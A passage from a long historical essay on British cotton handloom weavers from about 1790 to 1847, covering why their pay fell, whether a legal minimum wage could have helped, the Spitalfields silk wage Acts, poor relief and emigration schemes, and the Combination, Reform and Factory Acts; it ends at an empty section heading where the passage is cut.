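The royal commission gave ministers a reason to delay a decision, although they had opposed the inquiries of 1834 and 1837 and so had not created them for that purpose. On 21 December 1837 Fielden proposed a resolution calling for laws either to raise weavers' wages or to cut the taxes on their food and other necessities. Poulett Thomson asked the House to wait for the commissioners, several members agreed, and Fielden lost by 73 votes to 11. According to Hansard, Wakley warned that the report might take three or four years, and it took a little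 over three. Gillon withdrew another motion in March 1838 because the commission was sitting.

The weavers probably would not have won a minimum wage even without the delay, since the House had rejected Maxwell's bill by more than three to one before the commission existed. The delay may have mattered more for smaller measures, such as publishing prices.

The inquiries largely convinced MPs that the weavers were suffering, but MPs still disagreed about the remedy. In 1823 and 1828 opponents of a minimum wage doubted that the petitioners were in serious distress. By 1835 Bowring, who wanted the bill defeated, called their condition "most deplorable", and Poulett Thomson did not dispute it.

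The final report did not persuade all weavers to give up on a wage board. In March 1844 The Spectator reported a petition from 5,000 people at Leigh, in Lancashire, asking for a board of masters and workmen and for another select committee. They also complained that masters were evading the Arbitration Act. The government replied that it was considering changing that Act's rules on deductions from wages.

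## Why weavers' pay fell, and whether a legal minimum could have held it up

The royal commissioners of 1841 blamed the weavers' poverty on a surplus of weavers. The weavers more often blamed their masters or the power loom. A legal minimum could have addressed some of these causes but not others. Most of the fall in pay came before 1820, when Britain still had only 14,150 power looms, so the most familiar explanation, the power loom, fits the dates badly.

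### How much work the early power looms did

Loom counts would mislead if each power loom did the work of many hand weavers, but their speeds were closer than that. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2016) compares them in picks, or passes of the shuttle, per minute. Allowing for stoppages, a good hand weaver averaged about 65. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1803, made 35. Power looms reached about 65 by 1820 and about 100 by 1836.

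Slow looms could still compete because mills ran them for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women, who earned less than handloom weavers. Mills also used a dressing machine, patented in 1803, which coated the warp with flour paste before it went on the loom. This let one weaver, with an assistant, run two looms.

Allen assumes that a handloom weaver worked 47.5 hours a week. On that assumption, if mills ran six days a week, a power loom in 1820 did the work of 1.5 to 1.8 handloom weavers. The 14,150 power looms together did the work of 21,000 to 25,000 weavers, about a tenth of the 240,000 people then weaving by hand. The estimate that one boy with two looms could match fifteen cottage weavers would give a much higher share, but it applies to the better looms of the mid-1820s.

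Historians also disagree about when pay fell. Allen dates the collapse in wages to the 1820s, which would make the power loom a larger cause, although he also writes that the weavers' fortunes turned for the worse after Waterloo, in 1815. Acemoglu and Johnson, using Wood's averages, find that real earnings had more than halved by 1820. The Bolton figures also show most of the fall before the mid-1820s, so the earlier date is more likely.

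The power loom mattered more after 1820. A master had little reason to pay a handloom weaver more than it cost to weave the same cloth by power. The power loom can therefore help explain why pay for plain cloth never recovered, though it explains little of the first fall.

### Too many weavers, closed markets and weak bargaining

Weaving was easy to take up, so the workforce could grow quickly. Murray cites a parliamentary inquiry's figure of 50,000 cotton weavers in Scotland in 1803, six times as many as in 1792. Not all of them were new to weaving, since Scotland already had about 47,500 linen weavers in 1790, and many of those in the west moved into cotton.

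The number of weavers in Britain kept rising while their pay fell, which suggests that the supply of labour grew faster than the demand for it. If demand for cloth had simply fallen, masters would have needed fewer weavers. Weavers who worked longer to make up for lower rates added to the surplus of labour.

People had good reason to take up handloom weaving even as rates fell. Acemoglu and Johnson show that handloom weavers still earned more than factory workers until about 1815. After that, weavers found it hard to leave the trade, because cotton mills employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820 and no other industry nearby was growing quickly.

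War and trade slumps explain the sudden drops in pay better than they explain the long decline. If closed markets had been the main cause of that decline, pay should have recovered when the markets reopened. Britain's annual imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s, according to Acemoglu and Johnson, yet the weavers' earnings kept falling.

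Accounts of the decline often mention both undercutting by masters and weak bargaining by weavers, but these explanations differ on who gained from the lower pay. If masters undercut one another, buyers gained through cheaper cloth and masters had little extra profit to share, whereas if weavers simply could not bargain, masters kept the gain. Allen cites research that puts the return on capital in cotton textiles at about 13%, within the 10 to 15% that investors expected. This suggests that buyers received much of the benefit, but the evidence is weak because the figure covers the industry as a whole, not just the merchants who gave out yarn.

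These causes probably worked together. The trade was easy to enter, so it became crowded. Slumps led masters to cut rates, and weavers who could not lawfully combine had no way to restore the old rates when business improved. Nobody has figures that would separate the effects of these causes.

### Bythell and Thompson

E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) is one of the two best-known modern accounts of the weavers, both from the 1960s. Thompson treats the weavers as people who helped make their own history, and puts "obsolete" in quotation marks when he applies it to them. He objects to economic historians who see working people only as a labour force or as data for statistical series. He also argues that later events are a poor test of whether people acted sensibly, because the weavers' aims were "valid in terms of their own experience".

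According to Acemoglu and Johnson, Thompson argued that the factory system shifted power from workers to employers, and that the government helped by preventing workers from organising. The New York Review of Books noted his anger at a sociologist who praised how Parliament handled the weavers' unrest while rejecting one minimum-wage proposal after another.

Duncan Bythell's *The Handloom Weavers* (1969) examines the workforce's size, pay and disappearance. It challenges several accepted views of the trade but accepts that pay fell. Acemoglu and Johnson quote Bythell's description of the fall as "spectacular" and cite him for the point that weaving was easy to take up. He dated the wide use of the power loom to the 1820s.

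Bythell and Thompson disagree most clearly about how the trade ended. Bythell thought weavers left slowly until factory work of all kinds expanded in the cotton districts from the 1820s, so on his account the main obstacle to leaving was the lack of other jobs. Thompson, according to The Open University, argued that the trade died out because old weavers were not replaced and poverty killed others early. Later historians have disputed both Thompson's dates and his explanation, but few have searched local records for evidence of these early deaths, so that claim remains largely untested.

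The disagreement affects how useful a legal minimum looks. If the main problem was that the trade was crowded and weavers could not leave it, a higher rate would have attracted more people. If the main problem was the weavers' lack of power, a legal rate could have partly replaced the bargaining the law denied them. Both problems could have existed in the same trade, and the number of weavers and the ban on combinations are equally well documented.

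### Why Ricardo changed his mind about machinery

David Ricardo told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to say that he had been wrong. His new argument concerned what a capitalist's money pays for. The figures in this simplified version are invented:

1. A manufacturer starts the year with £1,000 of food and other necessities, enough to pay 100 workers £10 each. They produce necessities worth £1,100. He consumes the £100 profit and can hire all 100 again.
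2. The next year he has 50 workers build a machine. The other 50 produce necessities worth £550.
3. He again consumes £100. The £450 left will pay only 45 workers.
4. With the machine, those 45 workers produce £560 a year. After wages, the manufacturer has a profit of £110.

The manufacturer gains £10 a year, ignoring wear on the machine, but 55 workers have lost their jobs and total output has fallen by almost half. He bought the machine with part of the fund that had paid wages. The purchase is worthwhile to him as long as his profit rises, even if total output falls.

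The loss of jobs need not be permanent. If an employer saves the extra profit from a machine, he can eventually hire more people. Buying a machine with new savings need not reduce the money available for wages. Acemoglu and Johnson note that some economists think Ricardo expected the demand for labour to recover in the long run.

They think the weavers' distress probably influenced Ricardo. The economist John Barton had put a similar argument to him in 1817, and Ricardo had rejected it. In 1819 he joined the Commons committee on the Poor Laws, where he heard that many workers could not live on their wages. But no letter or speech records his change of mind. His argument also fits the 1820s and 1830s better than the first fall in pay, when mills had not yet bought enough power looms to divert much of the money that paid weavers.

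### What a minimum would have done: a worked example

The effect of a minimum depended partly on the weaver's share of the price of cloth. Allen finds that a standard 29-yard piece sold for an average of 279d between 1800 and 1814, of which 189d paid for the yarn. He calculates that the piece would have sold for 249d if weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage. A good weaver made just over two pieces a week, so this 12% difference in price was worth about 5s 3d a week to the weaver.

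In this invented example, a district has 1,000 weavers, each able to make two pieces of cloth a week. Each piece sells for 240d, of which the weaver receives 40d and the other 200d covers yarn and the master's costs and profit. At that price, buyers take all 2,000 pieces. Parliament then sets a minimum of 50d a piece for the weaver, and every master obeys. The last column assumes that the weavers share the work equally.

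| What happens | Pieces woven by hand | Total weekly earnings | Earnings per weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 2,000 | 80,000d | 80d |
| Masters pay the extra 10d from their profits | 2,000 | 100,000d | 100d |
| Cloth rises to 250d and sales fall by 5% | 1,900 | 95,000d | 95d |
| Cloth rises to 250d and sales fall by 30% | 1,400 | 70,000d | 70d |
| Sales fall by 5% and power looms take half the work | 950 | 47,500d | 47½d |

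The minimum raises the rate by 25%, to 50d a piece. Sales can fall by up to 20%, to 1,600 pieces, before weavers as a group lose money, because 1,600 × 50d = 80,000d, the same total they earned before. But if sales fall and masters do not share out the remaining work, some weavers earn nothing even when the group's total rises. At 1,900 pieces, 950 weavers could earn 100d each and 50 would have no work. At 1,400 pieces, 300 would have no work.

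If weavers were poor because they could not bargain, masters had profits to give up, and the second row is the most likely result. If undercutting was the main cause, masters had less profit to give up and buyers would have paid for the raise, as in the third or fourth row. The minimum would still have stopped one master from forcing the others to cut pay.

The gain could disappear in a crowded trade. If 200 newcomers joined to earn the higher rate, 1,200 people would share 95,000d and each would earn about 79d, slightly less than before the law. They would work shorter hours, though, each making about 1.6 pieces a week instead of two. This is a good reason to think a minimum needed the apprenticeship limits that many weavers also wanted.

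In a wartime slump, the minimum would have had to be lower, or weavers would have had to be willing to share out less work. Suppose demand fell so far that the district could sell 2,000 pieces only at 220d each. Without a legal minimum, the weavers' rate would fall to 20d a piece and their total earnings would halve to 40,000d. With a 50d minimum, they would earn more than that only if buyers still took more than 800 pieces at 250d.

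The last row depends on what power weaving costs. Suppose it costs 45d a piece, including the machine. Masters have no reason to switch to it while the hand rate is 40d, but a 50d minimum would make it cheaper than hand weaving. If power weaving cost 60d, they would not switch even with the minimum, and if it cost 35d, they would switch without it. A minimum speeds up adoption only when it lifts the hand rate above the cost of power weaving.

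### Whether cheap labour delayed the power loom

Allen's calculations suggest this effect was real. At the cloth prices of 1800 to 1814, a mill with dressing machines needed looms running at about 38 picks a minute to earn 15%. If weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, making cloth cheaper, the mill would have needed looms running at about 64, a speed power looms reached only around 1820. High pay therefore made poor machines worth using, and inventors could then improve them.

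Linen weaving in Ulster supports the argument. Power looms for cotton needed only small changes to weave linen, but Ulster manufacturers hardly used them in the 1840s, when a man would work a handloom for a shilling a day. They began to install them in the 1850s, after deaths and emigration during the Famine had made labour scarcer and raised wages. *The Industrial Revolution* likewise says that low pay discouraged English manufacturers from buying power looms.

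Humphries and Schneider (2020), in *Losing the thread*, dispute the evidence on hand spinners' pay behind Allen's wider theory that high wages led to the inventions of the period, though their argument does not concern weavers. Masters also had reasons besides cost to use machines. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, power-woven cloth could be slightly more expensive, but a mill could promise a delivery date, while a merchant might wait an extra two or three weeks for cloth from the villages. Some masters would therefore have installed power looms no matter how little weavers earned.

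A modest minimum had its best chance of holding up pay between 1808 and about 1820, while power looms were still few and slow. Even then, a law that restored the best wartime rates would probably have encouraged more masters to buy power looms. By 1835, when the Commons voted on Maxwell's bill, a minimum for handlooms alone was likely to speed up the loss of work in plain cotton cloth, as Bowring had argued. It could have done more for weavers of the fine or patterned cloth that power looms could not yet make well.

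### Silk weavers win a wage law

The silk weavers of Spitalfields, in east London, did have legal rates for half a century, which they won after years of disorder. In October 1763 several thousand journeymen broke into a master's house, destroyed his looms and burned his effigy. In May 1765 about 5,000 weavers marched to a minister's house to demand protection from foreign silk. Parliament made it a capital crime to break into a building to destroy silk in the loom, but Victoria County History's *Industries* (1911) records that weavers known as cutters kept slashing work in the looms from 1767 to 1769.

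Masters and workers agreed on rates during these years, but masters were not obliged to keep to them. Past Tense's *Today in London's radical history* (2016) recounts that anonymous handbills in April 1773 urged weavers, porters and coal heavers to rise and petition the king. Silk weavers gathered at Moorfields on 26 April. Magistrates met them and persuaded them to go home by promising a lasting settlement, which became the first Spitalfields Act.

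The Act let the aldermen of London and the magistrates of Middlesex set journeymen's rates at quarter sessions. It punished any master who paid a different rate and any journeyman who asked for or accepted one. It also limited each weaver to two apprentices. Parliament extended the law to mixed silk cloth in 1792 and to women in 1811.

The rate was therefore a maximum as well as a minimum. Magistrates seem to have set it mainly when the two sides could not agree. Fowell Buxton, an MP who spoke for the weavers, told the Commons in 1823 that a man who had lived in Spitalfields for forty years could remember only two applications from workmen. William Huskisson, the minister who wanted to repeal the Acts, replied that a third was under way, according to Hansard.

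### The objections of 1823 and the weavers' replies

Masters had called for repeal some years before the Commons received a petition for it on 9 May 1823. Less than two weeks later, Buxton presented a petition against repeal. It had 11,000 signatures, collected in three days, and the organisers had not let women or anyone under 20 sign. The cotton weavers' replies to their critics survive only as fragments in the debates of the period, so this petition is the fullest answer available from people who had worked under a legal rate.

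Critics said the law harmed the people it was meant to protect. The weavers answered that they had benefited from it, that it did not hold back industry, and that they were competent to judge. Both the weavers and the masters had a strong interest in the result.

Joseph Hume and Huskisson thought the law was driving the trade out of London to places such as Sudbury, in Suffolk, where masters could pay less. The silk weavers' petition does not seem to have answered this directly. The Norwich weavers answered it four years later, when they asked for one law for the whole kingdom. Weavers at Sudbury also petitioned to keep the London law, because they feared repeal would reduce their own living. Ricardo treated their petition as proof that the law helped London's rivals, but Sudbury's weavers may also have expected their rates to fall if London's did.

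Huskisson objected that a magistrate was no more fit to set the price of silk weaving than to settle a dispute between two mathematicians. The small number of applications to magistrates weakens this objection, because masters and weavers usually settled prices without them. Paisley's later price tables suggest the same was true of cotton.

Other members objected on principle. Ricardo asked why a magistrate should fix the price of labour but not of bread, meat or beer. Edward Ellice would have preferred to remove all such restrictions, but he pointed out that Parliament was proposing to remove one that workers valued while keeping several that hurt them, including the Corn Laws, the Combination Acts and the ban on skilled workers emigrating.

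Buxton admitted that the weavers did not understand political economy, but said its principles seemed to change every two or three years. Ricardo, who had published his own change of mind about machinery two years earlier, answered that "the principles of true political economy never changed".

The weavers also appealed to ratepayers, as the Bolton weavers had in 1799. They said the local poor rate was only three shillings in the pound and that repeal would raise it. Spitalfields shopkeepers made the same point in a petition. Alexander Baring gave little weight to either petition, because he expected shopkeepers to support their customers.

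### What the Acts did to pay and work

The Acts held up the rate. William Haldimand complained that the weavers' rates had risen since 1773 but never fallen, even when pay fell in other branches of the trade. He supported repeal, so he had little reason to exaggerate the law's success. The gap between London and Manchester silk rates that Bowring described in 1835 also suggests that the law made a large difference.

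The Acts' effect on employment is much harder to determine. Victoria County History calls it disastrous, reporting that more than 4,000 Spitalfields looms stood idle in 1793 and that two thirds of the weavers had no work in November 1816. It argues that weavers had either full pay or none because nobody could lawfully accept less than the full rate. Mises Daily's *The 1822 Refutation of the Spitalfields Act of Wage and Price Controls* (2010), published by a free-market institute, reaches the same conclusion.

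But figures in the same history weaken this case. A government inquiry in 1766, before there was any wage law, found 7,072 silk looms out of work. In 1831 and 1832, well after repeal, London's silk districts had between 14,000 and 17,000 looms, of which 4,000 to 5,000 stood idle in bad times. The counts may cover different areas, but they show no obvious rise in idle looms under the Acts. Fashion had turned from silk to cotton after 1785, and 1816 was a year of general depression. The law probably made slumps worse for some weavers without causing them.

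The evidence that the Acts discouraged new machinery is stronger. Magistrates had ordered masters to pay the same rate for silk made by machine as for silk made by hand. The petitioners for repeal said this was why London's looms had hardly changed since French refugees brought them to England. They may have overstated this to win their case, but an equal rate did remove much of the saving from using machines. This gave London's weavers some protection from machines, but only until firms elsewhere used machines to undercut London.

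### Repeal in 1824 and the limits of the comparison

Parliament repealed the Acts in 1824. Victoria County History says that repeal brought immediate relief to the local industry, and that the Jacquard loom, which made patterned silk easier to weave, helped it recover. But *The Industrial Revolution* says that silk weavers had been in great difficulty since 1824, in a crowded trade that was easy to learn. The idle looms of 1831 and 1832 fit the second account better. Britain also ended its ban on French silks in 1826, so repeal was not the only change.

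Some weavers later wanted the old law back. Dr Mitchell, an assistant to the royal commission, replied in 1840 that the Acts had secured a fixed price for labour but that no law could guarantee full employment. His point was fair, but weavers were not fully employed after the Acts were repealed either.

Silk weavers had advantages that cotton weavers lacked. The ban on French silk protected their market for most of the period, and Huskisson thought the wage law could not have lasted fifty years without the ban. Cotton goods made up 42% of Britain's exports by 1814–1816, according to Acemoglu and Johnson, and foreign buyers could look elsewhere if a minimum raised the price. Spitalfields also limited apprentices, and its weavers lived close enough together to notice a master who paid too little, while cotton weavers worked in hundreds of villages with no limit on newcomers. The cotton weavers'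 bill of 1835 did have one advantage over the Spitalfields Acts, in that it covered the whole kingdom.

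## Poor relief, emigration and moves into other work

English cotton weavers never won a legal minimum wage, but many could turn to their parish when their pay would not feed a family. Under a law of 1601, each parish levied a property tax, called the poor rate, to support people who could not support themselves. Boyer's *English Poor Laws* explains that most recipients got "outdoor relief", which meant money or goods to use at home instead of a place in a workhouse.

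### How parishes topped up weavers' pay

In southern England, magistrates often guaranteed farm labourers a weekly income that depended on the price of bread and family size. In the *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834*, Senior and Chadwick reprint a Cambridge scale of 1821 that allowed a couple with three children the price of 11 large loaves.

Lancashire's weaving districts had no fixed scale of relief. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes an 1833 report by a Mr Henderson, who found that parishes generally helped able-bodied weavers with more than two children under ten, topping up the family's earnings to 2s a head, or 1s 6d in some places. A family of six that could earn 8s would have received 4s at the higher rate and 1s at the lower. The family near Colne that could earn 12s in 1833 would have received nothing, although it had only 7s 9d left after its costs.

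Parishes based the allowance on what a weaver could earn at current rates if he worked hard, and did not make up the difference if he did less. Henderson thought this protected weavers from the idleness he saw among farm labourers on relief, but also drove them to work "beyond their powers".

Parishes adopted the practice at different times. According to The Open University, many weavers in east Lancashire already depended on parish top-ups in the late 1810s and early 1820s. Oldham had no such allowances in 1824, but by 1833 weavers were the only able-bodied men there who received permanent relief.

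### Whether relief subsidised employers

Critics argued that the allowances let employers pay less. Suppose a parish tops up a family's income to 12 shillings, and a master cuts his rate so that the family earns six shillings instead of eight. The parish's ratepayers now contribute six shillings instead of four. The family still receives 12 shillings, so it has less reason to refuse the lower rate.

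The best evidence for this comes from farming. Boyer shows that large farmers controlled many parishes in the grain-growing south. They laid off workers in winter and left them to collect relief, which shopkeepers, craftsmen and small family farmers helped pay for. Part of poor relief therefore subsidised the farmers who hired labour.

Poor relief is unlikely to have caused the first collapse in weavers' pay. Most of the fall came before 1820, and Oldham probably had no allowances in those years. Pay also fell in Scotland, where able-bodied adults had no right to relief. Allowances may still have helped masters keep pay low after it had fallen.

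Ministers made the same argument in 1826 when they refused state relief, saying that relief would encourage employers to offer even lower wages. The Open University calls this argument very weak, and it certainly was for weavers without work, who had no wages to cut.

### The new Poor Law in the textile districts

In their 1834 report, Nassau Senior and Edwin Chadwick called outdoor relief for able-bodied people the "great source of abuse". They recommended ending this relief and grouping parishes into unions under a central commission. Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act the same year, but left the rules on outdoor relief to the new commissioners. In principle, a weaver who was fit to work would now have to enter a workhouse to get help. Senior later chaired the royal commission on the weavers, so he helped shape official advice on both relief and wages.

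The commissioners met strong opposition when they tried to set up Poor Law unions in the industrial north in 1837, and Chartists, who campaigned for the vote, joined the resistance. In 1842 the commissioners issued an order that let unions give able-bodied men outdoor relief in return for work such as breaking stones. At least half of the relief had to be in food, clothing or other goods. A stricter order of 1844 banned outdoor relief for able-bodied men and women except in special circumstances. In *Outdoor Relief*, Higginbotham counts 396 unions under the stricter order alone, 81 under both, and 32 under the 1842 order alone. Most of those 32 were in the industrial north.

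The work test suited a man with no job better than a weaver who worked 14 hours a day for too little, because the weaver would have had to leave his loom to break stones. Historians disagree about how closely Poor Law unions followed the rules. Boyer cites research on nine towns and London parishes around 1850, where most working-age men on relief still received it outside the workhouse. But relief spending per head of population, adjusted for prices, fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841, while handloom weavers remained very poor.

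Scottish weavers relied more on charity than English weavers did. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, wealthy Scots gave more to relief funds in the slumps of 1819 and 1826 than people of their class would have given in England, because the English Poor Law already provided so much. The funds helped people who had no legal claim on their parish, but only for as long as donations lasted.

### Scottish weavers in Upper Canada

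Some Scottish weavers emigrated with government help. In 1820 the government opened a depot at Lanark in Upper Canada, now part of Ontario, to supply new settlers with land, tools and seed. Ontario Heritage Trust's *The Lanark Settlement 1820* reports that about 1,500 people had settled in the area by the spring of 1821. Most were unemployed Scottish weavers, former soldiers and their families. More than 1,800 other Scots arrived that summer. Some of the land proved unsuitable for farming, but the settlement survived.

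Emigration was an opportunity for those who went, but too few went to change the trade they left. Murray reports 84,560 working handlooms in Scotland in 1838. Even if all of the roughly 3,300 settlers had been weavers, they would have equalled only 4% of that number.

Parliament also paid for poor people from southern Ireland to settle in Canada. According to *Selecting Peter Robinson's Irish Emigrants*, it voted £15,000 for assisted emigration in 1823 and £30,000 in 1825, then another £10,480 in 1827 because the second scheme had gone over budget. Wilmot Horton, the minister who promoted these schemes, wanted settlers to have enough supplies to start their own farms. According to Hansard, he told the Commons in February 1827 that 120 of the families sent in 1823 together already owned property worth more than £7,000. That was about £60 a family, though Horton was not a neutral judge.

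### The emigration committee of 1826 and 1827

Horton also chaired a Commons committee on emigration that first sat in 1826. In December he presented petitions from Glasgow and nearby Calton asking for help to emigrate. Sir James Graham told the House that hand weavers earned no more than five shillings a week and that most owed a year's rent. He said they could not become power-loom weavers, and thought their distress might justify a grant of public money. Robert Peel, the Home Secretary, doubted that emigration could noticeably reduce the surplus of workers when it cost £20 a person, according to Hansard. At that price, moving a tenth of Britain's 240,000 cotton handloom weavers would have cost £480,000, not counting their families.

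The Select Committee on Emigration took up the weavers' case in its second report, in 1827, an extract of which appears as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*. The committee thought that growth in the cotton trade had at first absorbed nearly all the workers power looms displaced. A slump then reduced demand for cloth while the new looms made it easier to produce. Weavers could not easily move into other work because other trades were already full. The committee supported labour-saving inventions in general, but considered this change unusually large and badly timed.

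The committee proposed to send more than 1,200 families, or between 6,000 and 7,000 people, to British North America. A London charity for distressed manufacturing workers offered £25,000 if others provided £50,000, which the committee hoped to get from the government. The total of £75,000 came to between £11 and £12 10s a person, well below Peel's estimate, but the committee considered it enough to transport the families, feed them and settle them on land.

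The committee was most concerned about weavers who also rented a few acres in the countryside. They had used their earnings from the loom to pay high rents, so they suffered badly when weaving declined. They were also better prepared for life on a Canadian farm than weavers from the towns. But if each family had included three weavers, the plan would have removed only 3,600 of them, or 1.5% of the British total.

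No families emigrated under this plan. On 21 May 1827 George Canning, the prime minister, told the Commons that trade had improved and that everyone willing to work now had work, though wages were "not high". He had asked committee members that morning whether they still wanted the money, and they had said no. Horton confirmed that the grant had been intended only for handloom weavers and agreed that the emergency had passed, according to Hansard.

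The committee had reported little hope that a revival of trade would bring back the weavers' work, but its members now accepted a revival as a reason to drop the plan. Canning's test was whether weavers had work, but Fielden's survey six years later showed that families could have work and still be very poor. According to Hansard, Horton complained in June 1828 that nobody had acted on the committee's evidence and report.

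### Who left the loom and who stayed

Factories offered more jobs than the emigration schemes, but mostly to younger people and women. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early industrial revolution teach us about technology and work*, which summarises Acemoglu and Johnson's research, reports that Britain had twice as many handloom weavers as cotton factory workers in 1820. Factory workers overtook them in number in 1833. Combined with Wood's count of weavers, these comparisons imply that factory employment grew from about 120,000 to about 213,000 in 13 years.

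Few of the new jobs suited a displaced man. Allen models a mill with 100 power looms and dressing machines. It employs 50 weavers, each with an assistant, and most of its production workers are women. It has only 12 support jobs, including three mechanics, an engineer, a watchman and four warehousemen. By 1820 such a mill could do the work of 150 to 180 handloom weavers. Allen puts a power-loom weaver's pay at 11 shillings a week in 1818, more than the average handloom weaver earned in 1820, so a daughter could earn more in the mill than her father did at home.

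Tilly (1994), in *Connections*, finds that many weavers' families survived because wives and children went to work in spinning mills or power-loom factories. Men were less likely to change occupation, partly because some areas had few jobs considered suitable for them. The children's wages sometimes mattered more to the family than the father's. Tilly contrasts Lancashire with India, where British competition also ruined weavers but few factories opened to employ their families. Many Indian weavers turned to farm work.

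Dislike of factory discipline also kept some men at home, but the move to factory work seems to have been easier for weavers who already worked handlooms in a manufacturer's shed. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that employers in the West of England woollen trade apparently kept these weavers on as they introduced power looms, while cottage weavers suffered. This suggests that a weaver's existing place in a factory could matter as much as his skill.

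William Hickson, one of the royal commissioners, believed that by 1840 young men were either leaving the trade or earning better wages. He felt sorriest for old men with failing sight and limbs, whose children had married and gone. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, he expected them to stay at the loom "till they leave the world and the trade together". The commission's advice to leave the trade was of little use to them.

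By Wood's count, the trade shrank from 213,000 weavers in 1833 to 3,000 in 1862, an average loss of about 7,200 a year. But witnesses told Hickson in 1840 that nearly as many cotton handlooms were in use as ever. This surprised him because he had just seen 620 power looms in one room at Mottram, in Cheshire. He concluded that power looms had created a new market for most of their own cloth. Both accounts are uncertain, since Hickson relied on witnesses and Wood reconstructed his figures many years later. Tilly also finds, however, that power looms had replaced most handlooms by the 1860s.

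Much of the decline could have happened without anyone changing jobs. If weavers worked for 40 years and their ages were evenly spread, about 5,300 of the 213,000 would have retired or died each year, nearly three quarters of the average annual loss. This rough calculation supports Thompson's view that the trade shrank largely because nobody replaced the old weavers, though it does not show that poverty killed them early. Those who stayed fell far behind in pay. Allen finds that by the middle of the century, building labourers in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as handloom weavers.

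### Why ministers preferred relief and emigration to wage rules

Relief and emigration fitted the common view among ministers and economists that there were too many weavers. Emigration would reduce their number, and relief would keep them alive until they found other work. Neither policy regulated weavers' pay. A legal minimum wage would have put the cost on masters and their customers, whereas ratepayers and donors paid for most of the relief.

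Emigration could also appear to save ratepayers money. Hansard records Horton's example of Shipley, a farming parish in Sussex, where each surplus labourer cost the parish £25 a year. Sending 100 men abroad would cost £10,000, of which the emigrants might repay half. The parish could borrow the other £5,000 and repay it at £647 a year for ten years, instead of spending £2,500 a year to support the men. Hansard also records that Horton later gave notice of a bill to let English parishes borrow against their poor rates to fund emigration. Peel saw a further benefit, because settlers in Canada would buy British goods.

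Relief also helped keep order. In 1827, a year after the power-loom riots, Canning credited the London charity with keeping the country in "a state of tranquillity". Ministers could welcome such help without accepting a lasting duty to the weavers. When the emigration committee asked for public money, Canning said it was bad policy to spend large sums on "temporary and local distress".

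## The reforms that passed and the alliances behind them

Parliament never gave cotton weavers a minimum wage, but between 1824 and 1847 it passed other reforms that many of them wanted. It let workers form unions, gave the cotton towns seats in the Commons, limited factory hours and opened the country to foreign grain. Weavers had too few votes to win any of these reforms alone, so each depended on allies who supported it for their own reasons.

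### The right to combine

Joseph Hume, the radical MP who later opposed Maxwell's wage bill, took the repeal of the Combination Acts through the Commons in 1824. Francis Place, a London tailor, prepared the evidence and coached many of the workmen who gave it. Place expected unions to fade once workers no longer had the Acts as a grievance, which made repeal easier for MPs who disliked unions to accept. The bill passed with hardly any debate.

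A wave of strikes followed, and employers asked for the old laws back. Parliament compromised in 1825. Workers could still meet to agree the wages and hours they would accept, but anyone who used violence, threats, intimidation, "molestation" or "obstruction" could go to prison for three months. Magistrates decided what those words meant, so even peaceful pressure on a strike-breaker was risky. Handloom weavers could now legally form a union, but they still had no good way to stop someone in the next village from taking work at a lower rate.

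### The Reform Act of 1832

Earl Grey's governing Whigs cast most of the votes for the Reform Act, and most of its opponents were Tories. The first bill passed its second reading in March 1831 by one vote, 302 to 301. The House of Lords rejected a later version that October, and riots broke out in Nottingham, Derby and Bristol. The Lords gave way in June 1832, after the king agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them.

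The riots may have helped the bill, but they did not frighten all of Parliament into supporting it. In *How to Get the Snowball Rolling and Extend the Franchise*, Aidt and Franck analysed how MPs voted and found that the threat of revolution affected Whigs and Tories differently.

In the towns, the Act gave the vote to men who occupied property worth at least £10 a year. About one man in six could vote afterwards. Most handloom weavers lived in cheaper homes and still had no vote, but they gained some sympathetic MPs. Oldham received two seats and gave one to John Fielden. According to the Dictionary of National Biography's *John Fielden* (1949), he stood only because he hoped to get the radical journalist William Cobbett elected to the other. But Manchester elected Charles Poulett Thomson, who led the government's opposition to the wage bill.

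### Factory hours, 1833 to 1844

In 1830 Richard Oastler, a Tory land steward in Yorkshire, publicly compared child labour in Bradford's mills with slavery. Mill workers formed Short Time Committees to campaign for a ten-hour day. Parliament had already limited children's hours several times, most recently in 1831, but UK Parliament notes that those Acts had no enforcement procedures.

Men wanted shorter hours for themselves as well. Mills could hardly run without the women and children who worked beside the men, so limiting the hours of women and children could limit everyone's. A public meeting at Leeds in 1831 resolved that a restrictive Act would call "into employment many adult males". Workers could want to help themselves and also protect the children, many of whom were their own, so the Peel Web, a history site, goes too far in citing the resolution as evidence that child protection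 was a smokescreen.

Lord Ashley, an evangelical Tory and later Earl of Shaftesbury, led the campaign in Parliament from 1833. The government replaced his ten-hours bill with its own, which became the Factory Act of 1833. The Act:

- banned children under nine from most textile mills;
- limited children aged nine to 12 to 48 hours a week and required them to attend school;
- limited those aged 13 to 17 to 12 hours a day;
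- banned night work for everyone under 18;
- created four inspectors, who reported to the Home Secretary.

Young children got a shorter working day than the campaign had asked for, but men gained nothing, because mills could employ the children in shifts and keep adults working as long as before.

The inspectors made this Act different from earlier ones. According to *Factory reform in 1840s revised version* (richardjohnbr, 2011), they tended at first to defer to leading employers, but public agitation pushed them to be more independent. In 1836 the government tried to weaken the Act with a bill to let 12-year-olds work longer. Hansard records a warning that enforcing the existing law would put 35,000 children out of work. The bill got a majority of only two, and ministers dropped it.

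The number of children in textile factories fell from 56,000 to 33,000 in the years after the Act, according to *Factory Acts*, a summary on a Ruhr University Bochum website. Some of these children probably went to other jobs. Henry Labouchere, a minister, told the Commons in 1847 that children shut out of the mills had gone into fustian-cutting and pin-making, which he considered much harder work.

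The Factory Act of 1844 extended the 12-hour limit to women, cut children's hours to six and a half a day and required guards on dangerous machinery. It also lowered the minimum age from nine to eight. Ashley tried to lower the 12-hour limit to ten, but on 22 March the House rejected both his limit and the government's. Robert Peel, by then prime minister, made clear that his government would resign if ten hours passed. In May the House rejected Ashley's ten-hour clause by 297 votes to 159.

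### Who wanted ten hours, and why

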